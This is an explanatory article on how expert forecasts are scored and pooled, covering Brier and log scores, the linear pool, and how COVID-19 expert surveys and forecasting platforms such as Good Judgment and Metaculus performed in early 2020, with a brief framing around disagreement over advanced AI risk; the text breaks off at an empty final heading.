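# What expert disagreement in early 2020 teaches about combining divided expert views on AI risk

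## What does it mean to combine expert judgments, and how are they scored?

Combining expert judgments means turning several people's estimates of the same unknown into one estimate. This is most needed when a decision must be made before the outcome is known and the best-qualified advisers disagree widely. For example, a health minister who must decide this week whether to close schools cannot wait to learn which epidemiologist was right. The minister can trust one adviser, ask the advisers to agree on one answer, or collect a numerical estimate from each and combine the estimates by a fixed rule. An advantage of numerical estimates is that anyone can later compare them with what happened.

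Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the idea of combining judgments back at least to 1906, when Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was remarkably close to the true figure. Since the late 1960s, researchers have found that combined forecasts are, on average, substantially more accurate than the individual forecasts. Much of that work deals with quantities that have a long series of past values, such as economic growth or retail sales, which a new disease lacks. COVID-19 is still a useful case because experts disagreed about it early, often in numerical estimates, and many of the outcomes are now on record.

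Experts on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree at least as widely, and most of their forecasts have not yet come due. They dispute whether AI systems that match or exceed people at most kinds of work could cause a catastrophe, possibly even an existential one, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Those who consider the danger serious argue that developers cannot yet give such systems aims that hold up reliably in new situations, that people might be unable to correct a very capable system with the wrong aims, and that competition between companies and states leaves little time to solve the problem. They also point to deliberate misuse, such as making weapons. Sceptics reply that the argument has many uncertain steps, that developers will find and fix faults as engineers have with earlier technologies, or that talk of extinction draws effort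 away from addressing existing harms. Meanwhile, governments have to decide how much testing to require and whether to slow development.

### The first months of 2020

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations agency for health. Most of the events below come from WHO's dated record of its own response (WHO, 2020).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | WHO's office in China picks up a statement by Wuhan's health commission on cases of viral pneumonia |
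| 9 January 2020 | WHO reports that Chinese authorities have identified a new coronavirus as the cause |
| 13 January | Thailand reports the first confirmed case outside China |
| 22 January | A WHO mission to Wuhan reports evidence of spread between people |
| 23 January | China locks down Wuhan and other cities in Hubei province; WHO's emergency committee splits evenly on whether the outbreak is an international emergency |
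| 30 January | WHO declares a public health emergency of international concern |
| 7 March | WHO marks the passing of 100,000 confirmed cases worldwide |
| 9 March | Italy's government orders a national lockdown |
| 11 March | WHO describes COVID-19 as a pandemic |
| 24 March | India's government orders the whole population to stay at home |
| 4 April | WHO reports more than one million confirmed cases |
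| 8 April | The Wuhan lockdown ends |
| 18 May | Italy's national lockdown ends |

Advisers had little evidence at the start. An earlier version of the timeline from WHO (2020) lists 7,818 confirmed cases worldwide on the day WHO declared an emergency, with fewer than a hundred cases and no deaths outside China. The count passed a million about nine weeks later, and it always excluded infections that no laboratory had confirmed.

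In early 2020, advice about what was coming came from four kinds of source. Surveys put the same questions to a group of specialists, and a formal procedure for getting numerical judgments this way is called expert elicitation. Forecasting platforms are websites where members of the public, some of them generalists with excellent records, post probabilities and receive scores. Modelling groups use equations or simulations to calculate how a disease will spread. Official committees deliberate and give a government or agency their collective view, usually in words. Advice given in words is harder to check afterwards than advice given in numbers, because a phrase such as "high risk" has no agreed numerical meaning.

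### What makes a forecast checkable

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1, or 0% and 100%. Scoring it requires a deadline and an agreed way of deciding whether the event happened. "WHO will report more than a million confirmed cases by 30 April 2020" provides both, unlike "The outbreak may become serious."

A forecaster predicting a quantity, such as a number of deaths, can spread probability over all possible values. A shorter form is the prediction interval, a range that the forecaster says will contain the true value with a stated probability. A central 90% interval of 20,000 to 300,000 deaths leaves a 5% chance of fewer than 20,000 and a 5% chance of more than 300,000. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that this format suited the pandemic because forecasters worked under time pressure, and because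 outcomes varied so much between places and weeks that a fixed set of answer categories was hard to define.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. Intervals can be checked by counting how many contain the true value. *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions*, a study of local forecasts in England, compares the shares of true values that fell inside the 50% and 90% intervals with 50% and 90%. Such counts need many forecasts. If the questions are unrelated, a forecaster whose 90% intervals are exactly right will catch all of the first ten outcomes about 35% of the time, so ten out of ten is weak evidence that the intervals were too wide. During an epidemic the questions are rarely unrelated, because one wrong belief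 about how fast the disease spreads can skew a whole month of forecasts.

Well-calibrated forecasts can also be useless. If it rains on 30% of winter days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every winter morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which coat to wear. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes the usual standard, which is that forecasts should be as sharp (concentrated) as possible while remaining calibrated.

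The interval score, which Bracher and colleagues describe, combines both demands in one number, with lower scores better. It is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the true value falls outside it. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the size of the miss. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% interval of 1,000 to 2,000 cases, another gives 500 to 5,000, and the true number is 2,500. The narrow interval scores 1,000 plus 20 times 500, or 11,000, and the wide one scores 4,500. If the true number were 1,500, the narrow interval would score 1,000 and the wide one would still score 4,500.

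### The Brier score and the log score

For yes-or-no events the best-known measure dates from 1950. Write *p* for the forecast probability and *y* for the outcome, with *y* = 1 if the event happens and *y* = 0 if it does not. The Brier score is then

(*p* − *y*)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The scale varies between publications. The forecasting platform Good Judgment Open adds the squared error on "yes" to the squared error on "no", so its scores run from 0 to 2. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* gives 0.18 as the score for a 70% forecast of an event that happens. The same forecast scores 0.09 on the 0-to-1 scale.

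The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gives an event probability *p* scores ln *p* if it happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. The best possible score is 0, and every other score is negative. Some statisticians reverse the sign, so that lower is better.

Both are proper scoring rules. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a proper scoring rule as one under which forecasters can expect no other report to score better than their true belief. A scoring rule can easily lack this property, as Metaculus, another large forecasting platform, shows in its *Scores FAQ* with the example of a fair die. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability given to the actual outcome, with higher scores better, and the question is whether the die will show a six. Someone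 who correctly believes the chance is 17% would average 0.72 by reporting 17% and 0.80 by reporting 5%, so they would score better by exaggerating. Under the log score, reporting 17% averages −0.45, which is better than −0.54 for 5% or −0.51 for 30%.

The two scores treat very small probabilities quite differently, which matters for any question about catastrophe. If two forecasters give 1% and 0.1% to an event that then happens, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.980 and 0.998), but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who gave the event 0% would have a log score of minus infinity. To avoid this, Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. FluSight, a US influenza forecasting contest, cut the log score off at −10, but Bracher and colleagues note that the score is then no longer proper. If the event does not happen, the first two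 forecasters both receive nearly perfect scores on either measure, so one such question gives almost no evidence about which of them had the better estimate.

Waghmare and Ziegel add that two proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters in different orders, even with unlimited data. Choosing a rule therefore also means deciding which errors count most.

### The linear pool

The simplest way to combine probabilities is to average them. Statisticians call the result a linear pool. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, write it for *E* experts as

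*f*(*x*) = π₁*f*₁(*x*) + π₂*f*₂(*x*) + … + π*ᴇ* *fᴇ*(*x*)

Here each *f* with a subscript is one expert's probability for the value *x*, and the weights π add up to one. With equal weights, each expert has a weight of 1/*E*. Unequal weights and other formulas, such as averages of the odds, refine this basic case or replace it.

Averaging experts' best guesses can hide their disagreement. If one expert is sure that deaths will end up near 1,000 and another is sure they will end up near 100,000, the average guess is 50,500, which both would reject. The linear pool, which combines their whole distributions, puts half the probability near 1,000 and half near 100,000, so the combined forecast still shows the disagreement.

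If three forecasters give an event probabilities of 10%, 40% and 70%, averaging them with equal weights produces a pooled forecast of 40%.

| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Average of the three scores | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Pooled forecast (40%) | 0.36 | 0.16 |

If the event happens, the three forecasters' scores average 0.42 and the pool scores 0.36, an improvement of 0.06. This improvement equals the variance of the three forecasts. They lie 0.3, 0 and 0.3 from their mean, and the squares of those distances, 0.09, 0 and 0.09, average 0.06. The improvement is the same if the event does not happen.

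The reason is a short piece of algebra. Each forecaster's error has two parts, the gap between the pool and the truth, which is the same for everyone, and the gap between that forecaster and the pool. Square the sum of the two and average over the forecasters. The cross term disappears, because gaps from a mean add up to zero, and what remains is

average Brier score = Brier score of the pool + variance of the forecasts

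A variance cannot be negative, so the pool cannot score worse than its members' average score. If every member gives the same number, the variance is zero and the two scores are equal. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves the same relation for a wide family of scoring rules, with a general measure of disagreement in place of the variance. The log score is outside that family. The pool's log score still cannot fall below its members' average, because the logarithm is concave, but the size of the gain depends on the outcome. In the example, the gain is about 0.28 if the event happens and 0.10 if it does not.

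The average member's score is what a minister could expect from picking one adviser at random. The pool has no such guarantee against the best adviser. In the example, the forecaster who said 70% scored 0.09, far better than the pool's 0.36. The pool can't beat the best member on a single yes-or-no question, because the truth lies at one end of the scale and at least one forecaster is as close to that end as the average is. But it is hard to know beforehand who the best member will be. If the event had not happened, the 70% forecast would have been the worst of the three.

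Over several questions, the pool can score better than every individual forecaster. Suppose one forecaster gives 80% to each of two events, another gives 20% to each, and only the first event happens. Both forecasters average 0.34, while the pooled forecast of 50% for each event scores 0.25. When forecasters estimate a quantity, the pool can do better than all of them even on a single question, if some guesses are too high and others too low, as at Galton's ox competition. Wang and colleagues caution that errors rarely cancel so neatly in practice, because forecasters tend to use overlapping information and similar methods.

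That caution matters more than the guarantee when experts share a mistake. If three forecasters give 1%, 2% and 3% to an event that happens, the pool and the average member both score 0.96 to two decimal places. A pool can also be underconfident. Krüger shows that this happens when the members disagree and each member's confidence matches that member's accuracy. The pool's forecasts are then more accurate, on average, than its own spread of probabilities implies.

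### Deep uncertainty

We can average any set of probabilities as above, but whether the average is a sensible guide to action depends on where the probabilities came from. Deep uncertainty means that people cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes.

All three kinds of disagreement were possible in January 2020. A specialist could model the new outbreak on SARS, which health authorities contained in 2003, or on pandemic influenza, which spreads too fast to contain, and the two models led to very different expectations. Specialists who shared a model could still differ on its inputs, such as how many infections were going undetected. And two people with identical forecasts of deaths could disagree about how many weeks of closed schools and lost income were acceptable to prevent them. With advanced AI, the disagreement over models probably goes deeper.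 Some experts reason from the record of earlier technologies and others from the prospect of systems more capable than their makers, and there is no past case that both sides accept as the right comparison.

Experts in this position can still state probabilities, and anyone can average the numbers. If one adviser says 1% and another says 61%, the linear pool is 31%, and its Brier score will be better (lower) than the average of their two scores whether or not the event happens. But 31% may not follow from any model that anyone holds, and a minister who hears only that figure will not learn that one adviser considers the danger negligible and the other thinks it more likely than not.

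## How well did surveys of experts predict the pandemic?

A group of specialists began making numerical forecasts of the US epidemic on 18 February 2020, before any large computer model of it was public. Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich, then at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had invited 72 researchers who had spent much of their careers building or interpreting models of infectious disease. Forty-one took part, about 19 in a typical week. McAndrew and Reich asked 73 questions in 13 weekly surveys, 48 of which later had measurable answers. They released the pooled forecasts every week and sent them to state and federal health agencies.

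One question in the first survey was whether WHO would report more than 100 confirmed US cases on 1 April (McAndrew's slides, *Aggregating Expert Opinion on COVID-19*). Just over 60% of the experts thought it would, Reich recalled in *Here's How More Than 20 Infectious-Disease Experts See Coronavirus Playing Out*, a Rolling Stone article reposted by the music site This Song Is So Sick. The US count was already 11,274 when the article came out in March.

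### Confirmed cases a week ahead

At the start of each week the experts forecast how many confirmed cases the US would have by Sunday. Until 6 April each expert gave the smallest possible, most likely and largest possible number. McAndrew and Reich turned these into a triangular probability distribution, with a peak at the most likely number and no probability below the smallest or above the largest. From 13 April the experts divided their probability among a set of ranges instead. In both periods the combined forecast was a linear pool with equal weights.

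In the first four surveys, the pool's median was on average 51% below the number later reported. Over the other nine, the average difference was only 2.5%, but this makes the later forecasts look more accurate than they were, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The fifth survey, on 16–17 March, was still far too low. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) gives the survey's pooled 80% interval for 22 March as 7,061 to 24,180 cases. The count was 33,404, so the median must have been at least 28% too low. The sixth survey was closer, with a consensus of 117,000 cases for 29 March against a count of about 139,000, according to Hot Air (2020), a conservative US blog. Some of the remaining forecasts must have been too high for the average difference over the nine surveys to be so small.

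The pool's 90% intervals contained the reported number in all 13 weeks, including 22 March, when the narrower 80% interval missed it. McAndrew and Reich took this as a sign that the pool's uncertainty may have been too wide. But the evidence for that is weak, because well-calibrated 90% intervals would contain the number in all 13 weeks about a quarter of the time if the weeks were unrelated.

### Deaths by the end of 2020

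McAndrew and Reich asked experts five times between 16 March and 4 May how many people in the US would die of COVID-19 by the end of 2020. The median of the pooled forecast ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000. The COVID Tracking Project, which compiled figures from the states, counted 336,802 deaths, so even the highest median was about a quarter too low.

All five pooled intervals contained the outcome, but they were too wide to help a health official much. The one from 16 March started at 6,000 deaths, fewer than in a mild influenza season, and the one from 30 March ended at 1.7 million. The probabilities of passing particular thresholds were more useful. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 people in the US had died, the pooled probability was 66% for more than 100,000 deaths and about 45% for more than 250,000. Those numbers gave officials good reason to prepare for 250,000 deaths,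 whatever the median was. A computer model that the federal government used in late March forecast 81,000. The same experts put the chance of a second wave between August and December at 73%, and a large one occurred.

The wording and format of the questions may have affected the experts' answers. McAndrew's slides show that the question began with a reminder that recent influenza seasons had killed between 11,000 and 95,000 Americans, which could have pulled estimates down. In March the experts gave a smallest, most likely and largest number. On 20 April they instead gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, and on 4 May a 10th, 50th and 90th. Over those weeks the upper end of the pooled interval fell from 1.7 million to 517,000, then rose to 1.2 million. It is hard to tell how much of this movement came from experts changing their minds and how much from the changes in format.

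### Infections that nobody had counted

In seven surveys, the experts also estimated what share of all US infections laboratories had confirmed. The pool's median was between 6% and 16%. These estimates can't be scored because nobody will ever know the true share, but researchers later reconstructed the early epidemic using newer data. Three of the four reconstructions that McAndrew and Reich compare, all from early 2021, put total infections far higher than the experts' estimates implied. For early March, the gap was a factor of 100 to 1,000, and some of the later estimates imply that laboratories had detected as few as 0.1% of infections. By the end of April, the experts' figures and the reconstructions were much closer.

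The experts' estimates agreed well with those of the computer models of the time. McAndrew and Reich suggest that the experts may have been relying on those models, in which case the agreement provided little further evidence. An official who heard the same figure from a survey and from two modelling groups could easily have counted it as three independent pieces of evidence.

Underestimating the infections already present would also help explain why the early case forecasts were too low. Another explanation is that epidemiologists study how a disease spreads under given policies and have no special skill at predicting the policies. Readers debated this in comments on *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and one pointed out that a new government measure can't affect case counts within a week, because people take days to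 develop symptoms, get a test and receive the result. Unexpected lockdowns would also have made the forecasts too high, whereas these were too low.

### Forecasts under two policies

Later in the spring, McAndrew and Reich asked how many cases a state would have if it relaxed its restrictions and how many if it did not, which is closer to what a governor needs to know. The numbers below are seven-day averages of daily confirmed cases three to five weeks after the survey.

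| State and survey date | Forecast if restrictions eased | Forecast if they did not | Scenario the researchers judged closer to events | Error in that scenario | Error in the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, 27 April | 1,044 | 487 | Not eased | 18% | 75% |
| Texas, 4 May | 1,358 | 825 | Eased | 23% | 54% |
| Washington, 11 May | 554 | 332 | Not eased statewide | 5% | 76% |

In each state, the forecast for the scenario closer to what happened was much more accurate than the other. This is encouraging, but the comparison depends on the researchers' judgment of which scenario happened, and that judgment is debatable for Georgia. McAndrew and Reich matched Georgia with the stricter scenario because it extended its stay-at-home order for people at high risk, although it had already begun to reopen. Nobody can check the forecast for the scenario that a state didn't follow, so the three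 states don't directly test whether the experts correctly estimated the effect of reopening.

### The forecast for 29 March

The fifth survey is best known for a different question, about how many cases the US would report on 29 March, nearly two weeks later. FiveThirtyEight, a US news site that specialised in statistics, published a chart of 18 experts' answers. Their average estimate was about 20,000. The reported figure was 122,653, about six times as many, and the COVID Tracking Project counted 139,061. Katy Milkman, a professor at the Wharton business school, shared the chart on Twitter as an example of overconfidence.

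Recchia and colleagues worked out from the chart that the outcome was above the highest estimates of 15 of the 18 experts. It was also outside the pooled 80% interval of 10,500 to 81,500, so combining the forecasts did not correct the underestimate. *Peter's COVID Consolidated Brief for 2 April*, a digest on the discussion site LessWrong, noted that extending the exponential trend would have been much more accurate.

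Some readers doubted that the published date was right. In the comments on *Peter's COVID Consolidated Brief for 2 April*, one argued that the question had been about 23 March. The count that day was 42,152, still higher than the worst-case estimates of 13 of the 18 experts. The commenter withdrew the claim after another reader replied that several people had contacted those responsible for the article and learned that the data were correct but had not been in the published survey summary. On Twitter, a member of FiveThirtyEight's staff also appeared to stand by the chart.

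The surviving parts of the original summary fit that explanation. McAndrew's summary, *COVID19-Expert Forecast-Survey5-20200316.pdf* (2020), has a publication date of 18 March, and a forum thread called *expert opinions* reproduces five headline findings from it. They include a forecast of a threefold rise in reported cases over the next week, but no figure for 29 March. The pooled interval for 22 March ended at 24,180 cases and the one in FiveThirtyEight's article ended at 81,500, so the experts were very probably answering a different question in each case, and the date on the chart was most likely correct.

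A better defence of the experts is that they were forecasting confirmed cases, which depend on testing. US laboratories were running 10,000 to 15,000 tests a day around 17 March and about 100,000 by 29 March, according to Hot Air. Someone who knew exactly how many people were infected could still have badly underestimated the number of confirmed cases. The median forecast on Metaculus was about as far off on a similar question. But the growth in testing excuses the experts' central estimates better than their narrow ranges, because they knew that testing was limited and likely to expand, and a range from the smallest to the largest possible number should have allowed for that.

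The LessWrong version of *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts* first treated the experts' ranges as 80% intervals and said that about 14 of the 18 should have contained the outcome. Daniel Filan, a commenter, showed why this is wrong. If everyone on the site wrote down a central 80% interval for the roll of a 100-sided die, they would all choose roughly 10 to 90, so the result would fall in everybody's interval or in nobody's, even though each person was perfectly calibrated. Testing calibration therefore takes many questions, however many people answer each one. The author accepted this but replied that some of the ranges were so narrow, and so far from the outcome, that they were still evidence of overconfidence. That seems right, particularly because the experts had given what they considered the largest possible number, which the outcome should hardly ever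 exceed.

### A survey of UK experts and the public

Recchia and colleagues surveyed a wider group of 140 UK experts and 2,086 UK laypeople in April 2020, nearly all of them between the 7th and the 12th. The survey had four questions about where the pandemic would stand at the end of the year. For each question, participants gave a best estimate and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer.

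The researchers defined "expert" broadly. They recruited through social media and accepted people from the professions that journalists were calling for comment. The sample included 65 statisticians, 44 mathematical modellers, 35 clinicians, 19 epidemiologists and one virologist, with some people in more than one category. Recchia told the University of Cambridge that many people the media approached had relevant expertise, though not necessarily the most relevant.

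| Question (to 31 December 2020) | Outcome | Experts' median | Laypeople's median | Experts whose range contained the outcome | Laypeople whose range contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

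Only the first outcome is an official count. The other three are approximate because they are based on fatality rates that a team at Imperial College London estimated in October 2020. An error in those rates would affect all three.

A well-calibrated person would expect three of the four ranges to contain the outcome. The experts averaged 1.8 and the laypeople 0.5. Laypeople who scored in the top quarter of a numeracy test averaged only 0.7, so skill with numbers explains little of the experts' advantage. The experts' best estimates were also closer on every question. Their median for the worldwide fatality rate was too high, at more than twice the later estimate.

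The two groups disagreed more than their estimates of deaths suggest. The laypeople's median for infections was one-sixteenth of the experts', but their median for the UK fatality rate was four times as high. These errors partly cancel in an estimate of deaths, which may be why 20,000 and 30,000 are so close. Asking only about deaths would have hidden how much the groups disagreed about infections and the fatality rate.

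A smaller survey three weeks earlier found the same order. On 18–20 March, just before the UK's first lockdown, *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Cheese and Coulton, 2021) asked 823 UK adults to choose a range for the country's total deaths. The 99 doctors and nurses tended to choose higher ranges than the other participants, although the median answer in both groups was 1,000 to 10,000. Ten of the 99 chose a range above 100,000. The sample did not represent the country, because participants passed the questionnaire along through WhatsApp and email, and nearly three-quarters of them were under 40.

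Recchia and colleagues list several reasons for caution about their result. The four questions were related, participants had little incentive to be accurate, and they gave a best estimate before their range, which tends to keep the range close to that estimate. The people who sat on government committees may have been better forecasters than this sample. Still, the US modellers had much more relevant expertise, and their individual ranges for 29 March were also too narrow. Professionals in other fields also give ranges that are too narrow. Recchia and colleagues cite Lin and Bier's analysis of about 5,000 ranges that professionals gave on questions in their own fields. In each of the 27 studies analysed, the 90% ranges contained the truth less than 90% of the time.

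### How pooling widened the range

If individual experts were so overconfident, why did the US pool's 90% intervals for the coming week always contain the outcome? The answer is in how a linear pool treats disagreement. With equal weights, the spread of the pool has two parts:

variance of the pool = average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means

Suppose three experts expect 10,000, 20,000 and 60,000 cases, each with a standard deviation of 5,000. The pool's standard deviation is about 22,000, mostly because the experts' means are so far apart, so the pool is not overconfident even though every expert is. Pooling makes up for narrow ranges only to the extent that the experts disagree. If they had expected 10,000, 12,000 and 14,000 cases, the pool's standard deviation would be about 5,300, hardly more than each expert's own.

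The forecast for 29 March was closer to the second case. Only three of the 18 experts gave a range that reached the outcome. With equal weights, those three contributed a sixth of the pool's probability, so they would have needed to put an average of 60% of their own probability above the outcome for the pooled 80% interval to contain it. In a linear pool, a few experts can give some probability to an outcome the others miss, but it will stay in the tail unless those few are very confident in it.

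Even so, the pooled forecast was the most dependable in the US surveys. McAndrew and Reich could score probabilities on 44 questions, and the pooled forecast ranked in the top half of individual experts on 36 of them. Its average rank was at the 73rd percentile, higher than that of any expert who completed ten or more surveys. It was rarely the most accurate on any one question, however.

Some of the pool's advantage came from the answer format. If an expert's largest possible number was too small, that expert had given the actual outcome a probability of zero, which earns the worst possible log score. The pool would receive that score only if every expert had given the outcome a probability of zero. On weekly cases, the pool beat the median expert when experts gave a smallest, most likely and largest number. After they switched to assigning probabilities to ranges, the two did about equally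 well. On the last question about deaths, which used percentiles, the median expert beat the pool.

McAndrew and Reich compared individual experts with an imagined "unskilled forecaster" who, for questions in the three-number format, spread probability evenly between the lowest and highest values that any expert had named. On weekly cases, the median expert did worse than this forecaster in each of the first five surveys, and better in seven of the last eight. The experts began receiving weekly feedback on their earlier forecasts on 9 March, which may have helped, but by then they also had more data.

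McAndrew and Reich also tested whether performance weighting, which gives more weight to experts who have done better so far, could improve the pool. One version based the weights on past scores alone, and another also considered how widely each expert spread probability over the possible answers. Neither was significantly more accurate than equal weights. The researchers attributed this to inconsistent performance, with good scores in earlier surveys doing little to predict who would do well in the next one. This is a reason not to rely on a short track record early in an epidemic, but it is much weaker evidence that the experts were equally skilled. A real difference between them would have been hard to detect with 13 weeks of answers and a format that kept changing.

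## How well did forecasting platforms and superforecasters do?

Forecasting platforms assume that a person's track record shows how well they forecast, whatever their profession, and they rely on longer records than the US surveys could provide. By the end of January 2020, Metaculus and Good Judgment were both collecting forecasts about the new virus. Good Judgment is a company that runs Good Judgment Open and sells forecasts to businesses and governments.

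### How the platforms collect and combine forecasts

Good Judgment's main product is the combined forecast of its superforecasters, generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments. According to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, some qualified by ranking among the most accurate 1–2% of forecasters in tournaments that the US government funded from 2011 to 2015, and the others by later finishing in the top handful on Good Judgment Open. Open Philanthropy also announced there that it was paying for a public dashboard of the superforecasters' forecasts.

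The tournaments gave good evidence of skill at forecasting world events. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. AI Impacts cautions that this might not hold for other kinds of question.

On Good Judgment Open, a question about a quantity comes with a fixed set of ranges, and each forecaster divides 100% probability among them. Metaculus users move a bell-shaped curve left or right and stretch or squeeze it, and they can add up to four more curves if they think the outcome could fall in separate places. McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Chimeric forecasting* that people on both sites can revise a forecast as often as they like until the question closes. Both sites also show forecasters the current crowd forecast,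 which helps them notice when they have missed something. But it also means their forecasts are not independent, so a shared mistake can persist.

Metaculus gave more weight to users with better records rather than simply averaging everyone's answers. The researchers who ran the Good Judgment Project, which the company grew out of, also "extremised" the combined forecast by pushing it away from 50%. This helps when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, because together they have reason to be more confident than any one of them, but it makes a mistake worse if they all share it.

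### The WHO case count on 20 March

On 28 January 2020, Good Judgment Open asked how many total cases WHO would have reported as of 20 March. The count on 27 January was 2,798. The five possible answers ranged from "less than 10,000" to "more than 200,000". The public question drew 831 forecasters, about five times the site's average, and the superforecasters also answered it.

In early February the superforecasters predicted between 100,000 and 200,000 cases, according to the TIME article *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19* (Law, 2020). That was at least four times the count of about 24,000 that China was then reporting. But on 20 February they put the chance of more than 200,000 cases at only 3%, a figure quoted in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), a Slate Star Codex blog essay. Two weeks later they had seen no reason to change that forecast,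 according to *New blog*, a notice from the Winton Centre, a risk communication centre at the University of Cambridge.

The superforecasters' probability for 100,000–200,000 cases peaked at 96% in early March. By 13 March they had lowered it to 86% and gave a 13% probability to more than 200,000, according to *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), a weekly report from the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group. WHO's count passed 200,000 on 19 March and reached 509,164 eight days later.

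The figures available on 13 March did not justify so much confidence. The day before, WHO had reported 125,288 cases, a daily rise of about 7,000, or 6%, compared with about 5,000, or 4%, the previous day. Eurasia Group calculated that the count would reach around 190,000 by 20 March "at this rate", and added that it could easily pass 200,000 if the spread or the testing increased. Eight more days of 6% growth would have brought it to roughly 198,000. A nearly even split between the two top ranges would have been reasonable, because this projection was close to the boundary between them and growth was speeding up.

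### Scoring the forecast of 13 March

The two percentages Eurasia Group reported add up to 99%. The table puts the remaining 1% on the next lower range. This 1% may only be due to rounding, and it makes almost no difference to the score. On Good Judgment Open's 0-to-2 scale, the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors over all the ranges.

| Cases reported by WHO | Forecast | What happened | Squared error |
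|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 10,000 | 0% | No | 0 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 0% | No | 0 |
| More than 25,000 but less than 100,000 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 to 200,000 | 86% | No | 0.7396 |
| More than 200,000 | 13% | Yes | 0.7569 |
| **Brier score** | | | **1.50** |

An even split between the top two ranges would have scored 0.50 if either was right. Someone who knew nothing and gave 20% to each of the five ranges would have scored 0.80. The early-March forecast put 96% on the wrong range and scored at least 1.84, which was worse than the 13 March forecast.

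Law nevertheless listed this question among the superforecasters' successes, noting that the world "hit the 200,000 mark" one day early. That reading has some merit, because the boundary at 200,000 was arbitrary and few decisions would have depended on which side of it the count fell. The ordinary Brier score is also unaffected by the order of the ranges, so the superforecasters would have received the same 1.50 if they had put their 86% on "less than 10,000", which was already impossible.

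A variant of the score does take order into account. It treats the question as four yes-or-no questions, one for each boundary, and averages their Brier scores. On this measure the forecast of 13 March scores 0.38 and the absurd one still scores 1.50. But most of the improvement comes from boundaries that the count had already passed. On the only boundary still in doubt, the superforecasters gave the actual outcome a 13% chance, for a Brier score of 1.51.

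The distance from the boundary is therefore a weak defence. Forecasters who expected about 190,000 cases could have put much more probability on the next range up. That range had no upper limit, so it included every outcome in which the epidemic was out of control. A health official who heard "3%" in February would have concluded that such outcomes were very unlikely, which was misleading even if the range forecasters thought most likely was nearly right.

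Missing one question cannot show that forecasters are poorly calibrated. *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* treats the miss as evidence that the pandemic was very hard to foresee in mid-February, and the modellers' early underestimates support this view.

### Other early questions

Some of the other questions had answer ranges that were too low. On 21 February, Good Judgment Open asked how many deaths WHO would report by 1 June, with "more than 5,500" as the top answer. The count passed 5,500 by 15 March, eleven weeks before the deadline. In late March, the site asked how many UK cases would be confirmed by the same date, with "more than 145,000" as the top answer. The count passed that number by 26 April. In both cases, forecasters who expected a disaster had to choose the same answer as those who expected a moderately bad outbreak, so the site didn't record how bad they thought it could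 get.

On 28 January, when WHO had reported 80 deaths from the new virus, Good Judgment Open asked when the total would exceed the 774 deaths from SARS in 2002–03. The possible answers ranged from "before 15 February" to "not before 16 May". The question closed on 9 February, and the earliest answer was correct. The crowd's final forecast was 100%, but by then the outcome was known. To judge the crowd, we need to know how much probability it gave that answer in the first few days, which the closing forecast doesn't show.

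The same problem affects Metaculus's results. Its users forecast how many cases there would be in WHO's Region of the Americas by 27 March. In mid-March they were about as far off as the experts in the FiveThirtyEight chart, but by the time the question closed their median forecast was 98,700, and the outcome was 81,137. Anyone who saw only the closing forecast would conclude that users had been slightly too pessimistic.

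Forecasts made just before a question closes can still be informative if the question isolates the important part of an outbreak. Tamay (2020), in *How many total confirmed cases of coronavirus will be reported*, asked Metaculus users to forecast the worldwide count on 2 March, and their final median was about 5% too high. On a companion question about cases outside China, the final median with a day to go was 7,850, which was 14% below the outcome of 9,170. Nearly 90% of known cases were still in China, where growth had slowed, so the worldwide total didn't show how fast the virus was spreading elsewhere.

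Metaculus also gives a crowd forecast a baseline score, which is negative if the forecast did worse over the life of the question than spreading probability evenly across the scale. The baseline score was −13.9 on the question about cases outside China. The crowd's peer score, which compares it with individual users, was 51.2, so combining the forecasts produced one that was much better than the typical user's but still worse than an even spread.

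### Good Judgment's review of its own record

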